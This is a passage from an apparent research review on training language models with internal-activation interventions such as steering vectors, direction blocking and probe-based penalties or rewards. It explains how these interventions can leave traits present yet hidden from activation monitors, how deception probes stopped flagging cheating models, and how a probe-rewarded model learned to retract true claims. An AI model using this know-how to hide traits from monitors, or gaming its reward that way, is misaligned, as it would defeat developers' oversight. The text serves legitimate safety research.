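−∂*L*<sub>LM</sub>(*h* + *αv*)/∂*h*

and under a probe penalty it is

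−∂*L*<sub>LM</sub>(*h*)/∂*h* − *λ* ∂*p*<sub>probe</sub>(*h*)/∂*h*

The second term of the penalty version pushes the probe score down regardless of the text. If two models make identical predictions and differ only in whether the probe detects the trait, a probe penalty gives the undetected one a lower loss, so training favours it. Steering gives both models the same loss if their predictions also match with the vector added.

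The push from steering also fades during training, because it comes from errors in the steered model's predictions, which training corrects. The fall from −0.0226 to −0.0040 illustrates this. A penalty on the probe's score keeps pushing as long as a lower score would reduce the penalty, even if the model already fits its data perfectly.

A monitor's reading can be inaccurate even when training does not reward a low one. The activations at layer 20 move away from the trait during training, so at least part of the correction happens at or before that layer. If training instead corrected the excess only by making the layers after the steered one respond less to the trait direction, the activations at layer 20 would stay the same and a monitor there would overstate the trait. That would be a much safer mistake than understating it.

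### Other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement for five more traits on the same model and for the evil persona on three other models. Where possible, they chose steering strengths based on how much of a harmless habit the model still learned. Otherwise, they used the default of 2. The table gives the cosine before training and the judged trait score after it. It also includes inoculation prompting, which asks for the trait in the training prompts.

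| Setting | Strength | Cosine, no vector | Cosine, with vector | Score, unprotected | Score, steered | Score, inoculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
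| All capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0055 | −0.0238 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimism, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0062 | −0.0331 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.0186 | −0.0233 | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.0112 | −0.0248 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

With the vector in place, the gradient is attenuating in all nine settings. However, the size of the shift is a poor predictor of how well steering works. Among the evil settings, Llama has the largest shift, yet more than half of its evil score remains. Steering removes pirate speech and capitals entirely, and this may be because a single direction captures a style better than something as varied as malice. Steering again took optimism below its starting level, which was 77.7 in the original model.

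Hallucination is the trait that preventative steering clearly fails to prevent. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering shifts the gradient strongly, but even a strength of 9 lowers the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Qwen3-4B, the score was practically the same with steering at a strength of 3 as without it (98.5 against 99.2). A slightly different version of the gradient measure showed that the gradient on Qwen3-4B was already attenuating at five layers without steering, and no strength up to 12 made it amplifying. Tang and colleagues, who also steered at one layer, ended with hallucination at 70.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B and 94.6 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B at their highest strength.

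The Qwen3-4B case matters for monitoring because the model learned to hallucinate almost completely even though the training data initially pushed it away from its own hallucination vector. Sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B began in much the same way. With steering against evil at a strength of 2, the average push was also attenuating from the first step, yet the model still reached 33.3 for evil. An average push that is attenuating can include some tokens with an amplifying push. The trait can also enter through directions that both the vector and a monitor built from it miss, as in the flattery example.

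It is unclear why Chen and Arditi succeeded with hallucination. They steered at all layers, and they trained on true facts, whereas Grant and colleagues and Tang and colleagues trained on made-up answers. An experiment that changed only one of these factors at a time could show why.

A vector can also be flawed from the start. Grant and colleagues meant to build Qwen3-4B's evil vector from 1,000 answers, but the model refused to play an evil assistant in nearly all of them, and the judge rated none of them evil. The resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it gave no protection. The result in the table comes from a new vector, which the team computed by running evil answers from Qwen2.5-14B through Qwen3-4B.

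All these scores depend on a judge model. When Grant and colleagues rescored 192,000 answers with Llama-3.3-70B, evil scores were typically about eight points higher, but none of the 5,005 statistically clear differences between settings reversed. The comparisons are therefore more reliable than the exact numbers. The error margins reflect variation between answers, not between training runs.

### Inoculation prompting

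The usual explanation of steering fits inoculation prompting better than it fits steering itself. In the main version that Grant and colleagues tested, each training conversation begins with a prompt that asks for evil answers, chosen at random from three. An evil answer is expected after such a prompt, so the model has less to learn from it.

The measurements fit this. The prompts lowered the average loss on the evil answers from 3.703 to 3.358 and the cosine along the evil vector from 0.0122 to 0.0023, which is close to zero but still slightly amplifying. Neutral prompts raised the loss to 3.831. When Grant and colleagues combined the prompts with the vector, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.25 instead of 0.75, because the prompts had already supplied most of what the vector could usefully add.

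As expected without a reversed push, inoculation does little for a model that already has the trait. In the second round of evil fine-tuning, steering improved the trait score by 61 points, while the three prompts improved it by only 0.7. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a milder case, where it lowered a model's score from 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points, but plain continued training achieved about half of that reduction. Steering lowered the same model's score to 2.1.

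Inoculation often prevents a new trait better than steering does. It clearly outperforms steering on Llama and Qwen3-4B, and it helps against hallucination, where steering mostly fails. It works less well with more prompts. The evil score ends at 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. But the single prompt, like a strong vector, also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

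Grant and colleagues tested whether a prompt acts like a steering vector by averaging the change that the prompts cause in the activations and adding it as a vector at every layer. These vectors protected the model, with an evil score of 13.0, but in a different way from the prompts. The gradient they produced had an average cosine of 0.428 with the inoculated gradient, compared with 0.665 for the plain gradient. Adding the full change at each layer may overshoot, so vectors constructed another way might produce a gradient closer to the inoculated one.

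### Steering inside reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the training text is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so adding a steering vector while the model writes also changes the training data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, put steering vectors into this kind of training, but for the opposite purpose: they want the model to acquire the behaviour. Their method builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favours those with above-average reward. VSPO samples the answers at different steering strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer earns a reward for being correct plus a bonus proportional to its strength:

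*r* = *r*<sub>0</sub> + *αβ*

Here *β* is the steering strength, and *α* sets the weight given to the behaviour. The update is then applied to the model without the vector, which learns to write what the steered model wrote and so acquires the vector's effect.

On a broad set of knowledge and reasoning questions, VSPO raised Qwen3-4B's score for expert-like explanations from 26.3 to 64.3, according to a judge model. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for expert style reached 30.6. VSPO also raised accuracy from 44.0 to 75.4 per cent. In another test, where users included misleading claims in their questions, accuracy rose from 23.6 to 64.2 per cent. This amounts to training against a form of sycophancy by steering the model towards independent reasoning so that it learns to reason that way.

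Preventative steering applies the vector when training computes the loss, so the model learns less of the trait or moves away from it. VSPO instead applies the vector while the model writes and leaves it out of the update, which moves the model towards the behaviour. A developer who made the same choice when adding a trait vector during reinforcement learning could teach the model the trait they meant to prevent.

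VSPO doesn't reward a low reading on a monitor either. Its bonus depends on the strength that the developer chose for an answer, and the model cannot increase it by changing its activations. But Zhang and colleagues did not test a monitor on the trained models or try preventative steering.

Their work helps with one worry from the toy model, that a vector computed before training may stop matching its trait as the model changes. They applied the same expert-style vector to versions of the model from different stages of training, and it kept moving the answers in the intended direction. The steered answers also became more expert-like as training went on. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared directions for three concepts before and after reinforcement learning on programming problems. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99 for each concept, even in a model that had the opportunity to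 cheat on the task. Neither result covers a run where a trait vector is active during the updates and training pushes against that direction.

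## Blocking a direction instead of supplying it

Preventative steering adds the trait vector to the activations. A developer could instead remove that direction, so that training cannot use it to build the trait. In real models, blocking has prevented a trait entirely in some experiments and made no difference in others, depending largely on where the developer applies it. In one case, the trait came back during a longer run while the blocked features stayed inactive, much like the detour in the toy model.

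### What each block removes

Let *v̂* be the trait vector divided by its own length, so that *h·v̂* is the projection. Concept ablation replaces every activation at the chosen layer with

*h′* = *h* − (*h·v̂*) *v̂*

and the later layers work from *h′*. They lose everything the model had stored along *v̂*, including anything useful that the direction carried before fine-tuning.

The same operation also changes the training signal. If *h* moves a little along *v̂*, *h′* stays exactly where it was, so the loss doesn't change. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

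∂*L*/∂*h* = ∂*L*/∂*h′* − (∂*L*/∂*h′* · *v̂*) *v̂*

This is the gradient at *h′* without its component along *v̂*, so the earlier layers get no signal to increase or decrease their output along the trait direction.

Gradient removal applies only the second formula, so the model initially makes the same errors as in ordinary training, and the gradient differs only in the removed component. Under ablation, the model has to predict the text without the direction, which changes its errors and therefore the gradient in every direction.

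Neither block stops the activations from moving along *v̂*, because updates computed from the remaining gradient can still shift them in that direction as a side effect.

### Removing the push and reversing it

Grant and colleagues tested gradient removal on their evil data, along with two stronger manipulations. At the output of all 28 layers, they took the direction *g* = −∂*L*/∂*h* in which training pushes each token's activation, and computed its component *s* = *g·v̂* along the evil vector. Then they replaced *g* with one of these:

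- Removed: *g* − *sv̂*
- Forced to attenuate: *g* − *sv̂* − |*s*|*v̂*
- Forced to amplify: *g* − *sv̂* + |*s*|*v̂*

Forcing keeps the size of the push at each token and fixes its sign. Each run lasted one epoch (a single pass through the data, or 147 steps), so the scores differ from those of the three-epoch runs in the previous section. The table gives the evil score, with the coherence score in brackets.

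| Training on evil data | Unchanged | Removed | Forced to attenuate | Forced to amplify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90.0 (89.4) | 89.6 (89.5) | 0.5 (81.8) | 96.1 (31.0) |
| Steering, strength 2 | 23.6 (89.3) | 43.2 (88.7) | 0.4 (90.9) | 91.5 (64.3) |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 (97.6) | 1.1 (97.9) | 0.1 (92.5) | 90.7 (44.1) |

In the unprotected model, removing the component made almost no difference, but reversing it prevented the trait. Forced amplification produced the trait even from normal data, which contains nothing evil. The score rose from 0 to 97.7, though coherence fell to 47.5. The same manipulations along a random direction left the unprotected model's score between 90.2 and 91.8.

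Reversing is a far larger intervention than removal, which helps explain the gap between them. The average push along the evil vector is tiny, partly because pushes at different tokens cancel, and removal deletes this small component. Reversing forces a push in the same direction at every token, so nothing cancels and the effect accumulates over tokens, layers and steps. The 0.5 mainly establishes that the sign of the push can matter.

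Forcing also can't continue for long without breaking the model. When Grant and colleagues forced attenuation for three epochs, the projection of the model's activations went from −22.8 to −859.8, while ordinary fine-tuning moved it by 6. The loss fell at first, then climbed to 7.61, and coherence dropped to zero. The toy model diverges for the same reason. Pushing *a* down makes the error larger, and a larger error makes the next forced step larger. Steering at a moderate strength avoids this because its push shrinks as the model adjusts. The collapsed model would look exceptionally clean on a monitor of the evil vector, even though it can no longer write coherent text.

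With the component removed, steering lowered the score by 46 points instead of 66, or about 70 per cent as much. Most of steering's protection in this test therefore came from changes to the gradient in other directions. Inoculation prompting protected just as well with the component removed, so its protection doesn't depend on that component.

The trait score of 89.6 with gradient removal fits the toy model's prediction that training produces the trait despite such a block, but it doesn't show how. The model may have learned evil along other directions, or the side effects of other updates may have moved its activations along the evil vector anyway, in which case a monitor would still detect the trait. Grant and colleagues report trait scores for this run but not its projection onto the evil vector, so the result is evidence that the block fails but not that it hides the trait.

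### "Not fighting backprop"

Goodfire's claim that such blocks eventually fail comes from a February 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist and a co-author of the gradient experiments above. McGrath calls the essay's design principle "not fighting backprop" for short, where "backprop" means backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients.

The essay makes this claim in a footnote without data, and it gives no run length or score for its pirate-speak example. McGrath also mentions ways of modifying the gradient that training has not yet got around in the company's experiments, but he does not describe them. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, includes a stronger version of the claim. The host summarizes McGrath's view as saying that models have so many dimensions that gradient descent will "inevitably" find a way around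 a block.

The published evidence is narrower. Fel and colleagues derived the regrowth of a blocked concept for a linear model, and in the evil experiment gradient removal failed within a single epoch. Nadaf tested a second language model. When the persona directions were removed from the weight gradients, 26.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the block, and the model learned the narrow task in its training data about as well as before. In both experiments, the block made no visible difference within an ordinary run, rather than holding for a while and then giving way. These results support the claim about gradients for the two settings tested, but a claim about what eventually happens in every case would need many more results.

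They also don't extend to concept ablation. Goodfire lists both concept ablation and preventative steering among the work that inspired its approach, so its principle is not simply that supplying a direction is better than blocking it.

Subtracting the direction is a better example of steering against the training data. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent, while subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to training making up for the deficit that subtraction leaves along the persona direction. This is consistent with the toy model, where the trait output after steering is 0.75 − *s* and so exceeds 0.75 when the strength *s* is negative. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only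 once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The easiest path

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda accepts that gradient descent could break any intervention. But gradient descent usually takes the easiest path, so he thinks a block only has to be harder to break than an acceptable alternative is to learn.

Pirate-speak offers no such alternative, and answers that are evil on every subject leave little room for one. The argument applies much better to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad financial advice, makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. In that case, the model can learn to give bad financial advice and otherwise stay the same, without being penalised in training.

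Models nevertheless tend towards the broad solution. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual mind in a language model, summarises earlier experiments in which shifting a persona gave gradient descent steeper, lower-loss paths than learning the narrow behaviour did. In Nanda's terms, the desired alternative exists but the model disprefers it, so a block has to outweigh that preference.

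Nanda, who took part in the original work on concept ablation fine-tuning, says it "seems to somewhat work". Nadaf's ablation appears to offer stronger support, since it prevented misalignment completely, while ablating random directions left misalignment practically unchanged at 27.5 per cent. But Nadaf's ablation also removed the narrow behaviour, as the model's adherence to its training task fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

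So the ablated model did not learn the easier, narrow solution, and it seems not to have learned the broad one either. Giving reckless advice in one field may depend on the persona that Nadaf removed. Nadaf also scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so anything that raises alignment everywhere lowers measured adherence to a harmful task. A better test of Nanda's argument would leave the narrow behaviour intact.

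### A trait that returns in the second epoch

*BLOCK-EM* comes closer to that test and includes longer runs. Its main experiments fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The aim is a model that gives bad financial advice but otherwise behaves normally.

The method finds the features to block with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. It compares the original model with a misaligned one at layer 20 and lists the features that changed most. It then keeps the 20 that can cause misalignment when used to steer the original model, and reduce it when used to steer the misaligned model in the opposite direction.

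The block is a penalty and not a projection. For a feature that rises with misalignment, it adds

*λ* · max(0, *z* − *z*<sub>base</sub>)²

to the loss, where *z* is the feature's value in the model being trained and *z*<sub>base</sub> its value in a frozen copy of the original. Features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature past its original value in the bad direction.

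After one epoch without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent and a weight of 100,000 to 2.8 per cent, although 12 per cent of answers were incoherent at the higher weight. The model still gave bad financial advice, as it was trained to. Across six kinds of harmful training data, a weight of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93 per cent and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4 per cent. As Nanda's argument predicts, the model learned the narrow behaviour when the penalty blocked the broad one.

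In runs of several epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. With a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned after two epochs, compared with 40 per cent for the unpenalised model after one. The penalty stayed near zero throughout the run, so the 20 features had not come back.

Further tests give a fairly good idea of how misalignment returned despite the block. It returned even with all the layers after the block frozen, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to produce it on their own. Another test ran the misaligned model alongside the original and, at each new token, replaced the misaligned model's activation at layer 20 with the original's. Misaligned answers vanished, although every later layer still had its trained weights. The signal for misalignment must therefore already be present at layer 20, in directions that the 20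 features don't cover.

A new search at that layer found other features that could steer the model towards and away from misalignment. On average, they had about 60 per cent of the effect of the original set. When the penalty covered both old and new features, 100 in all, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer runs. The number of features also mattered in the one-epoch runs, where misalignment dropped sharply only once the penalty covered about 13. Blocking a single trait vector would probably leave the model many more ways to learn the trait.

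Longer training can also increase misalignment when there is no block. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) examined checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning its task. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently. The misalignment that returned in *BLOCK-EM* may therefore be partly due to overtraining in general, as well as to the model learning a way around the block. In either case, a developer who stops training once the model has learned the task gives it less time to learn a way around the block, and may lose little task performance.

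### A monitor on the blocked direction

A monitor that read the 20 penalised features would probably have passed the model from the two-epoch run, even though about a third of the model's answers were misaligned. This is uncertain because the penalty compares the features on the training text, while a monitor would read them on the model's answers to other questions, where they might behave differently.

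If the features stay low there too, the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence about whether the model has the trait. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 90 per cent of models with a trait and 5 per cent of models without it, and a developer thinks a model is as likely to have the trait as not. Without a block, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of the trait from 50 to about 10 per cent. If, with the block, the monitor raises no alarm for 95 per cent of models, whether or not they have the trait, the absence of an alarm leaves the probability at 50 per cent. The developer could not see anything wrong with the monitor, which gives the reading the block was designed to produce.

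Concept ablation could make the reading uninformative in a less predictable way. The earlier layers receive no training signal about the blocked direction, so once the developer removes the ablation, the projection onto that direction is the original model's value plus the side effects of other updates. Whether it is low or high, the projection would not reflect what the model learned without using that direction.

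In *BLOCK-EM*, the trait was hidden from the original monitor but not from that type of tool, since the second search used the same sparse autoencoder at the same layer and found usable features. However, the search started from a model already known to be misaligned and relied on judges who could recognise misaligned answers. A developer would have trouble doing the same for a trait such as deception, which may leave no trace in the text.

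Even without a block, such a monitor may miss part of the trait. Nadaf took a model that had become misaligned in ordinary fine-tuning and removed the persona directions while it wrote its answers, but misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. Removing directions at that stage may be a weak intervention. But if the rest of the behaviour runs through other directions, the model already uses them before any block is applied, and training only has to strengthen them.

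## Training against a probe: as a penalty, as a label and as a reward

A developer can use a probe's score in training as a penalty in the loss, as a label for which of two answers is better, or as a reward in reinforcement learning. These uses put very different pressure on the probe. The gradient of a penalty specifies how to change the activations so that the score falls, whereas a label or a reward only makes some texts more likely than others. In published experiments with labels and rewards, probes have mostly kept working.

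### The gradient of a probe penalty

Wehner and Fritz add the penalty *λ* · *p*<sub>probe</sub>(*h*) to the ordinary loss on the text. Their probe's output is *p*<sub>probe</sub>(*h*) = σ(*w·h* + *b*), where the function σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating the penalty gives the push that it adds to each training step:

−*λ* ∂*p*<sub>probe</sub>/∂*h* = −*λ* · *p*<sub>probe</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>probe</sub>) · *w*

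This push always points along −*w*, the probe's weights with their signs reversed, which lowers the score more than any other movement of the same length. The formula doesn't include what the model writes, so the step lowers the score whether or not behaviour changes. The push is strongest at a score of 0.5. At 0.01, where the probe classifies the text as clean, the push has only about 4 per cent of that strength, so the penalty has little further effect.

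Supervised fine-tuning adds a further problem because the training text is fixed. The model writes nothing during training, so it can't lower the probe's score on toxic text by writing something kinder. It can only change its activations so that the probe scores the same text as less toxic. The developer hopes that this will also make the model's later writing less toxic. It may, if the model uses the direction the probe measures to produce toxic words, but the loss does not reward less toxic writing.

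In their review of earlier work, Wehner and Fritz note that models trained against a detector can learn to evade it while continuing the unwanted behaviour. Goodfire accepts that naive versions of the penalty have this problem.

### Penalties and labels on the same trait

For their own small experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version rarely gives toxic replies. They fine-tuned it for one epoch on 10,000 comments, with and without a penalty from the toxicity probe. Then they had it reply to 100 new toxic comments and used a text classifier to count the toxic replies.

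For the labelling version, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one and the reply with the highest score the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones by minimising

*L*<sub>DPO</sub> = −log σ( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻)] )

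Here *y*⁺ is the preferred reply and *y*⁻ the rejected one, *π* is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and *π*₀ is the probability under the original model. The constant *β*, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model near the original. The probe labelled the replies before training began, using the original model's activations, so it does not appear in this loss and later changes in activations cannot alter the labels.

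A comparison run repeated DPO with labels from the text classifier and no probe. The table gives the share of toxic replies and the AUC of three kinds of probe after training. Before training, the model gave toxic replies to 22 or 23 per cent of the comments.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
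| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, labels from the text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

(For the run without a penalty, the first AUC column shows the same probes, which played no part in that run.)

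The penalty had very little effect. A drop from 38 to 35 per cent is three replies out of 100, and each percentage has a sampling error of about five points. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once. In a separate comparison of penalty settings, the model without a penalty ended at 40 per cent, and the run that used ten probes in turn ended at 37, at what appears to be the same setting.

That comparison also varied the weight *λ* from 1 to 1,000, with three ways of combining ten probes. Toxicity ended between 32 and 42 per cent and did not improve steadily as the weight increased. In the toy model, a larger penalty weight also gave no benefit in the end, though results this noisy can't confirm that the cause is the same.

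The penalty also lowered the probes' AUC only slightly compared with plain fine-tuning, by 0.016 to 0.032 for the probes in the loss and by about 0.01 for the held-out probes. Retrained probes did as well as without a penalty, so a linear probe could still detect the toxicity. The model predicted the toxic comments almost as well as before, which suggests the penalty hardly interfered with what it learned from them.

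The AUC of 0.942 may understate the damage. If all the scores fell together, as Wehner and Fritz believe, a developer who kept the old alarm threshold would miss more toxic replies than the AUC suggests. They don't report how many alarms the old threshold would have raised.

The probe-labelled runs changed behaviour more, cutting toxicity from 23 per cent to 14 or 15. Labels from the text classifier cut it to 11 per cent, but the same classifier also scored the final replies, so that run was trained directly towards the measure used to test it. Wehner and Fritz did not expect the probe to outperform the classifier on a trait so easy to check in the output.

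Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the probes because the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected replies, and the features behind the probe's scores help it do so. This is plausible but untested. It is also hard to say how much of the difference between DPO and the penalty comes from the gradient, because the training text and the goal differed too. The fine-tuned models learned to imitate toxic comments, while the DPO models learned to prefer some of their own replies over others. Wehner and Fritz also point out that high AUCs after DPO don't show whether the model has stopped representing toxic replies or still represents them and writes something else.

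### Why every claim needs a control

The lowest AUC in the table, 0.770, comes from probes retrained after DPO on the text classifier's labels, a run in which no probe influenced training. A developer who had used a probe in that run and measured the same AUC would naturally have blamed the probe.

Training changes a model's activations, so a probe fitted beforehand may work less well afterwards even if it wasn't used in training. To show that using a probe in training damages later monitoring, a researcher therefore needs to measure how much worse probes work on that model than on a second one, trained without the probe on similar data until its behaviour changes by a similar amount. By this measure, the toxicity penalty slightly harmed the probes used in the loss, and training on probe labels did no harm.

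The 0.770 is uncertain because the model gave toxic replies to only 11 per cent of comments, which left a new probe few toxic examples to learn from. The remaining toxic replies may also be borderline cases, since DPO had already pushed the model away from the replies the classifier scored as most toxic. But toxicity was nearly as rare after DPO on one probe's labels, and retrained probes still reached 0.926, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

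A larger effect of the same kind appears in reinforcement learning. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues on a programming task that models could solve by cheating. General deception probes started with an AUC of about 0.99. After ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward, their AUC on the cheating was between 0.38 and 0.66, no better than guessing for some probes.

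The models had also become more willing to call the cheating acceptable, which may be why probes for deception no longer detected it. A new probe fitted to examples from the task detected it perfectly. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not make the activations drift further. So a developer who had never used interpretability in training would still have had a deception monitor that no longer worked, and would have had less reason to check it.

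### A reward without a gradient through the probe

In simplified form, a step of reinforcement learning changes the weights *θ* in proportion to

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) · ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of several answers that the model has written to a prompt, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is its reward, *r̄* is the average reward of the group, and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A probe score can enter only through *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, which the formula treats as a plain number. The derivative passes through the probabilities of the words and never through the probe.

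Suppose the probe gives four answers rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so training raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the others. All four answers come from the same weights, which always produce the same activations for a given text. Two copies of one answer would therefore get the same reward, so training can't reinforce one over the other for its activations alone. If drift in the activations adds 0.1 to every reward, the differences from the average stay the same and so does the update.

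*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* credits Taufeeque and colleagues with a general proof that such methods put no direct pressure on activations to fool a probe. Indirect pressure remains, because training reinforces any answer that keeps the unwanted behaviour but happens to score well, and the weight updates may also change the activations. If the probe reads the model being trained, those changes can alter later rewards, sometimes by different amounts for different answers.

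Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model removes this last route. The frozen copy reads each answer, and the reward is

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*<sub>probe</sub>(*h*₀(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>))

where *h*₀ stands for the frozen copy's activations. Nothing about the trained model's own activations can affect this number. The frozen copy and the probe together act as a text classifier, and the model can only improve its reward by writing different text.

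Using a probe as a reward resembles ordinary practice. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that a reward model with a linear final layer is basically a probe on a language model's last activations. Developers have used such reward models for years. Another commenter predicts that rewards will do more harm than penalties, arguing that a penalty breaks one specific probe while a reward teaches the model something that works against many. Nanda replies that experiments should decide. The best-documented experiment so far gives no sign that rewards do more harm.

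### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe rewards to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. They collected long answers to about 20,000 factual questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check roughly five million claims in them with web search. Gemini found about 23 per cent of the claims unsupported. Its labels served to train four probes on the original model's activations, and training then ran as follows:

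1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe finds the spans that state checkable facts, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. Any claim that scores at least 0.7 gets a flag.
3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct a flagged claim and writes a sentence to that effect. It does this 32 times for each claim.
4. A reward probe grades each retraction or correction on the frozen copy's activations, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

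The frozen copy also gives a written assessment of whether each sentence is readable and specific, and unreadable sentences get a negative reward regardless of their probe score. Another term keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of a recent version of itself. Both measures make it harder to get a high score with strange text.

Two of the probes detect false claims and select which ones the model works on. The other two grade the result, and they are the only probes that contribute to the reward. Training therefore did not put the detection probes under the optimization pressure that most worries critics.

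The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on keeping the probes running after training. Detection probes flag claims as the model writes, the model inserts a correction or retraction into its answer, and a reward probe picks the best of 32 candidates. With its own corrections in view, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, which accounts for 35 points of the reduction. The corrections themselves account for another 13. Without the probes, the trained model hallucinates 10 per cent less, with about 15.8 false claims per answer instead of 17.5. It still makes about 63 claims per answer, so the improvement does not come from saying less.

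Comparisons with other training signals favour the probes. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues replaced the probes with written grades from Gemma itself, and the trained model hallucinated more. Gemma's activations apparently contain better information about its mistakes than its written judgements do. In a single run, supervised fine-tuning on the examples used to train the reward probes did not change the model's own hallucination rate.

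#### Whether the probes still worked

The untrained model serves as a control for the detection probes. The probes caught 62 per cent of the false claims in its answers. They caught 61 per cent of those in the trained model's answers when reading the trained model's own activations. False alarms rose from about 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. These figures are averages over three evaluation seeds, and they are good evidence that the probes still worked after training.

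The comparison is less favourable when the model inserts corrections as it writes. In that setting, the detection probes caught 62 per cent of the untrained model's false claims but only 56 per cent of the trained model's. Training may have made false claims harder to detect, or better corrections may have prevented the more obvious errors, leaving a larger share that were hard to detect. The figures don't distinguish these explanations. The reward never included the detection score, so training didn't directly reward the model for avoiding detection.

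Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes differently. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections or retractions, once from the frozen copy's activations and once from the trained model's. As graded by Gemini, the choices dealt with about 55 per cent of correctly flagged claims in both cases. The probes could therefore still rank candidates equally well after 360 training steps as targets. However, a ranking does not change if all the scores shift together, so this test, like an AUC, cannot show whether an old alarm threshold would still work.

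Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations. It says that no gradient flows through the probe because the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. But a reward sends no gradient through the probe even if the probe reads the model being trained. The frozen copy does protect against drift, but none of the configurations in the paper trains with a probe on the changing model, so the experiment can't show how much that protection mattered.

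The study also lacks a control trained with a different reward. The ideal comparison would train a second model to the same accuracy using grades from Gemini, then test the same probes on it. The team estimates that grading with Gemini would have cost about $344,000 for 300 steps, compared with $3,800 for the probes, which explains why nobody has run this comparison.

#### What the reward taught besides accuracy

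After training, the model almost never stood by a true claim that the detection probes had flagged, a side effect that the headline figure does not show. The untrained model stood by such claims in 29 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the seed. The trained model had learned to retract or "correct" whatever the probes flagged, which is unsurprising because keeping a claim earned no reward.

The overall reduction of 58 per cent already subtracts these new errors, which are rare because there is only about one false alarm per answer. Still, they show that when the reward depended only on text, the model's behaviour shifted towards whatever the scoring rules favoured, including giving up true statements. The probes kept working, so a developer who checked only the probes would have missed this shift.

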